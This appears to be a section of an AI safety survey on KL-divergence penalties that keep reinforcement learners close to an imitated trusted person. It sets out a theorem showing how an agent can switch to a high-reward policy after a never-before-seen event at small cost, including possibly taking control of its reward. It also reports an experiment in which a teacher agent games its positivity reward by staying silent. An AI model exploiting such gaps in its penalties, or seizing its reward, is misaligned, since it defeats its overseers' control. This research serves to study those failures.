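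### Taking the zeros from a trusted person

A designer can't list every action an agent should avoid. One alternative is to train a policy ρ to imitate a trusted person, and to penalise the agent when its own policy π departs from ρ. The usual penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(π ‖ ρ), which is infinite if π might take an action to which ρ gives zero probability. Any finite limit on the divergence therefore prohibits that action.

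As Brennan and colleagues describe for two actions, the policy that best trades reward against this penalty has the form

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) · exp( γ · reward(a) )

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty. This looks like Bayes' rule, with the imitated policy as the prior and the exponential as the likelihood. A zero in ρ stays zero, but a small probability may not. Suppose ρ gives opening a laboratory valve a probability of one in a million. If opening it earns enough extra reward to make γ times the difference equal to 20, the agent opens the valve with odds of about 485 to 1. Brennan and colleagues caution that such a penalty is not equivalent to their Beta prior. One difference is that enough real rounds outweigh the imaginary rounds in a Beta prior, while a penalty of fixed strength doesn't weaken with experience.

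Whether ρ contains any zeros depends on how developers obtain it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates ρ by counting actions in the data. In a situation that appears in the data, an action nobody took gets probability zero, even if the situation came up only once. In a situation that never appears, all actions get equal probability, so in a new emergency with ten possible actions, the worst one gets a probability of 0.1. The theory in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) instead assumes that every available action has at least some fixed positive probability. This keeps the penalty finite, so it can't be used to prohibit an action.

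Language models normally give every sequence of words some positive probability, but training may be unable to raise a very small probability. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods failed completely on a task that the starting model never solved by chance, even though two ran about five times longer than the others. All four succeeded on a version that the model already solved about 20 percent of the time. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *The Invisible Leash?* that after training on verifiable rewards, the problems models could no longer solve outnumbered those they could newly solve, at the numbers of attempts tested.

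These results suggest that the starting model can act as a strong prior over actions. But they offer only weak reassurance about safety, because they concern solutions that are hard to find by chance, whereas a harmful shortcut may be much easier to find.

### Why an open-minded imitator weakens the penalty

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty becomes unreliable when ρ is a Bayesian model of the trusted person. Suppose a technician never opens the valve, but the imitator gives opening it a probability of 0.005. The imitator is within about 0.005 nats of the technician by the measure that imitation learning tries to minimise. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the technician is infinite.

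Their main theorem concerns an imitator with a universal prior over theories of the technician, so each extra bit in a theory's program halves its weight. Let E be an event that has never happened but that a short program can recognise, such as the laboratory's clock reaching a new year. For every theory of the technician, the imitator also considers a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and then follows a policy π that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The variant's program is longer by at most

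Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, U is the agent's reward function, v is the value that π must exceed, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant.

Until E happens, no data can distinguish a theory from its variant. The variants therefore keep a combined weight of at least 2^−Δ, and the imitator assigns anything π might do at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π assigns it. So the total divergence of π from the imitator is at most Δ bits, no matter how long the agent runs.

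If Δ is 60 bits, switching to π incurs a one-time penalty of about 42 nats. A penalty limit of 0.01 nats per decision would permit the switch over about 4,200 decisions. More demonstrations barely help, because they only remove some of the simple events from those that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

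Cohen and Hutter's mentor-guided agent relied on a similar construction, a theory that matches the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward. That theory made the agent cautious, whereas the variants here make the imitator permissive. The imitator may be wrong to follow Cromwell's rule about what the technician might do in a new situation.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy incurs little penalty, but not that the policy is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue for the danger separately, on the grounds that a capable agent might secure the highest reward by taking control of the reward itself. They also acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic.

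Other penalties may be worse. A limit on total variation distance lets the agent move some probability to an action that ρ gives zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise its expected reward, which is the behaviour the limit was meant to prevent. This is true even if ρ is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether real models behave similarly by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the language model Mixtral playing the student. Another model scored the student's replies for positivity, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral also served as the imitated policy, and they limited the agent's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

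With an allowance of 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scorer rated as neutral, giving a steady reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, and further silence added little because Mixtral by then assigned it a high probability. With 10 nats, the agent could not stay silent throughout but used almost its whole allowance trying. Longer conversations with the same total allowance didn't make silence less frequent, even though the divergence per word was smaller.

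As judge, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent. This is fairly good evidence that an agent can use a modest allowance to switch to a simple behaviour that the penalty was meant to discourage. The experiment doesn't test the part of the theorem about unprecedented events, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator. A commenter on the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests also checking whether a high-level summary of the agent's behaviour looks normal. This check might detect a teacher who never speaks, but nobody has shown that it would detect subtler behaviour.

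### Recovering the zero

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which uses the lowest probability ν(a) that any leading model gives an action. If the correct model μ is among the leading ones, ν(a) is never higher than μ(a), so

D(π ‖ ν) ≥ D(π ‖ μ)

Any limit on divergence from ν is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the technician. If the technician would never open the valve, ν assigns zero probability to opening it, so an agent with a finite limit can't open it, even if the designer doesn't know that the valve is dangerous.

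This requires the correct model to have positive prior weight and the cutoff for leading models to be low enough, as with the cautious set. The technician's probability of opening the valve also has to be exactly zero. If it is one in a billion, an allowance of 10 nats lets the agent open the valve with a probability of slightly more than one half.

The leading models may also disagree so much that ν gives every action a probability of zero or close to it, and then the agent has to stop or ask for help. Nobody has found a practical way to approximate this imitator for a large language model. An ensemble of models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

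The later design by Ebtekar and Cohen also leads an agent to avoid unfamiliar actions, but does so by making it consider a large loss, −L, that it has never experienced. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent now earns 0.9 per step and a new scheme could earn it 1. If L is 1,000, a chance of just over one in 10,000 that the scheme leads to the loss is enough for the agent to reject it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's reward-seeking policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has triggered it. The agent's average shortfall compared with its best mentor still shrinks towards zero.

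### Zeros on facts and zeros on actions

A system that assigns zero probability to a hypothesis can't learn that it is true, whereas assigning zero probability to an action stops the system from taking it. In the laboratory, a system that gives zero probability to the theory that the procedure is dangerous allows the procedure whatever the sealed trials show. A system that is banned from running the procedure but gives that theory a nonzero prior won't run the procedure before or after the trials. Its harm estimate still changes with the results, so the designer can use that estimate to decide whether to keep the ban.

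Brennan and colleagues prohibit an action by assigning zero prior probability to a fact. Their assistant withholds the document because it is certain that humans never reward sharing. If humans later reward sharing in half of 2,000 rounds, this assistant still puts the frequency at zero. An assistant with a uniform prior and a separate ban on sharing would put it at one half and still withhold the document, and it could report that the ban seems to be wrong. The separate ban therefore seems clearly better for a designer who wants a prohibition.

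Banning an action can still cause harm. An agent forbidden to open a relief valve can't prevent an explosion when pressure builds up, even if it predicts the explosion accurately. The ban also prevents the agent from learning by experience that the action is safe, so evidence of safety has to come from sealed trials or from other people. Brennan and colleagues note that their model doesn't include asking for clarification or deferring to a human, either of which might make a strict ban less harmful.

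The system also needs facts to determine which actions a ban covers. Suppose the rule is never to release toxic gas, and the system's prior gives zero probability to the reaction that produces the gas. The system will then run a procedure that causes this reaction and release the gas, while estimating that it has followed the rule. A ban on opening one valve depends much less on the system's theory of chemistry, but it blocks the valve's harmless uses and doesn't cover other ways of releasing the same gas.
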